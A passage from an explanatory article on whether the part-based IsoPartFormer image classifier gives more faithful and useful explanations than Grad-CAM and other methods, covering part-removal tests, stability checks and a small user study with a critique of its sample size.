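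They also compared IsoPartFormer with its full-attention version, this time by painting over the pixels of each part. On CUB, the gain was 9.2 points with isolation and 3.4 without it; on cars, 7.7 and 3.8; and on aircraft, 5.4 and 2.2. The two versions have the same parts and the same kind of explanation, so this is good evidence that isolation improves the ranking. Grad-CAM can't be scored on this test because it has no parts to rank.

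IsoPartFormer's map was also the most stable. When the researchers slightly changed the photographs, its ranking of the pixels correlated 99.4% with the original, compared with 93.9% for Grad-CAM and 83.4% for the B-cos ViT. Stability alone proves little, but IsoPartFormer's explanations also depend on the trained model. When the researchers replaced its class prototypes with random values, the correlation between the old and new contributions fell from 1 to 0, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 1.5%.

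A better reference would be an image in which the experimenter can cleanly measure how much each part matters. Tomczyk and colleagues point to *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of synthetic birds with removable parts. Removing a beak leaves a complete picture of a beakless bird instead of a photograph with a hole in it. The earlier *SIC* results used synthetic birds of this kind, and plain B-cos maps did far better on them than ProtoPNet. But those models were convolutional, so the ranking may not hold for transformers, where attention changes when a part disappears.

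### Can people use the maps?

Tests on pixels don't involve the people the explanations are for. Tomczyk and colleagues cite a survey that found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test explanations with people. The studies of prototypes and class-specific attention described earlier mostly tested whether participants found an explanation clear or recognised the traits it highlighted. A harder test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do.

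Tomczyk and colleagues ran a pilot study of this kind with 33 participants, using birds from CUB and four types of explanation. Participants tried to pick the true species from four candidates, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. They also tried to predict the model's decision and rated their confidence.

The last column shows how much higher their average confidence was when they were correct than when they were incorrect.

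| Explanation | Predicted the model's decision (%) | Picked the true species (%) | Picked it when the model was right (%) | Difference in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 51.5 | 43.4 | 57.1 | 0.63 |
| ProtoViT | 46.5 | 39.4 | 54.0 | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.4 | 40.4 | 49.0 | 0.36 |
| PDiscoFormer | 33.3 | 25.3 | 30.0 | −0.14 |

IsoPartFormer did best on every measure, but built-in maps didn't always beat Grad-CAM. Participants correctly predicted PDiscoFormer's decisions less often than decisions explained with Grad-CAM, and with PDiscoFormer they picked the true species no more often than by guessing. They were also slightly more confident when they were wrong. The results didn't match the removal tests either. ProtoViT's claimed contributions match the effect of removing parts much less closely than PDiscoFormer's do, yet people predicted ProtoViT's decisions correctly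 more often. ProtoViT's explanations show matching patches from training photographs, which may help people compare species even when the evidence didn't come from those patches.

The study is too small to settle whether IsoPartFormer beats Grad-CAM. The researchers report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer. The percentages fit 99 answers per method, or three from each participant. If so, IsoPartFormer leads Grad-CAM by three answers in picking the true species and by 13 in predicting the model's decision. The second lead is more promising, but its standard error is about 7 answers, even before allowing for repeated answers from the same person.

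The explanations also seem to have helped little when the model was wrong. The figures suggest that the model was wrong in about half the trials, and that participants picked the true species in roughly 30% of those trials with either IsoPartFormer or Grad-CAM, and in 20% to 25% with the other two. That is close to guessing, in the cases where a doctor or a birdwatcher would most need to notice the error.
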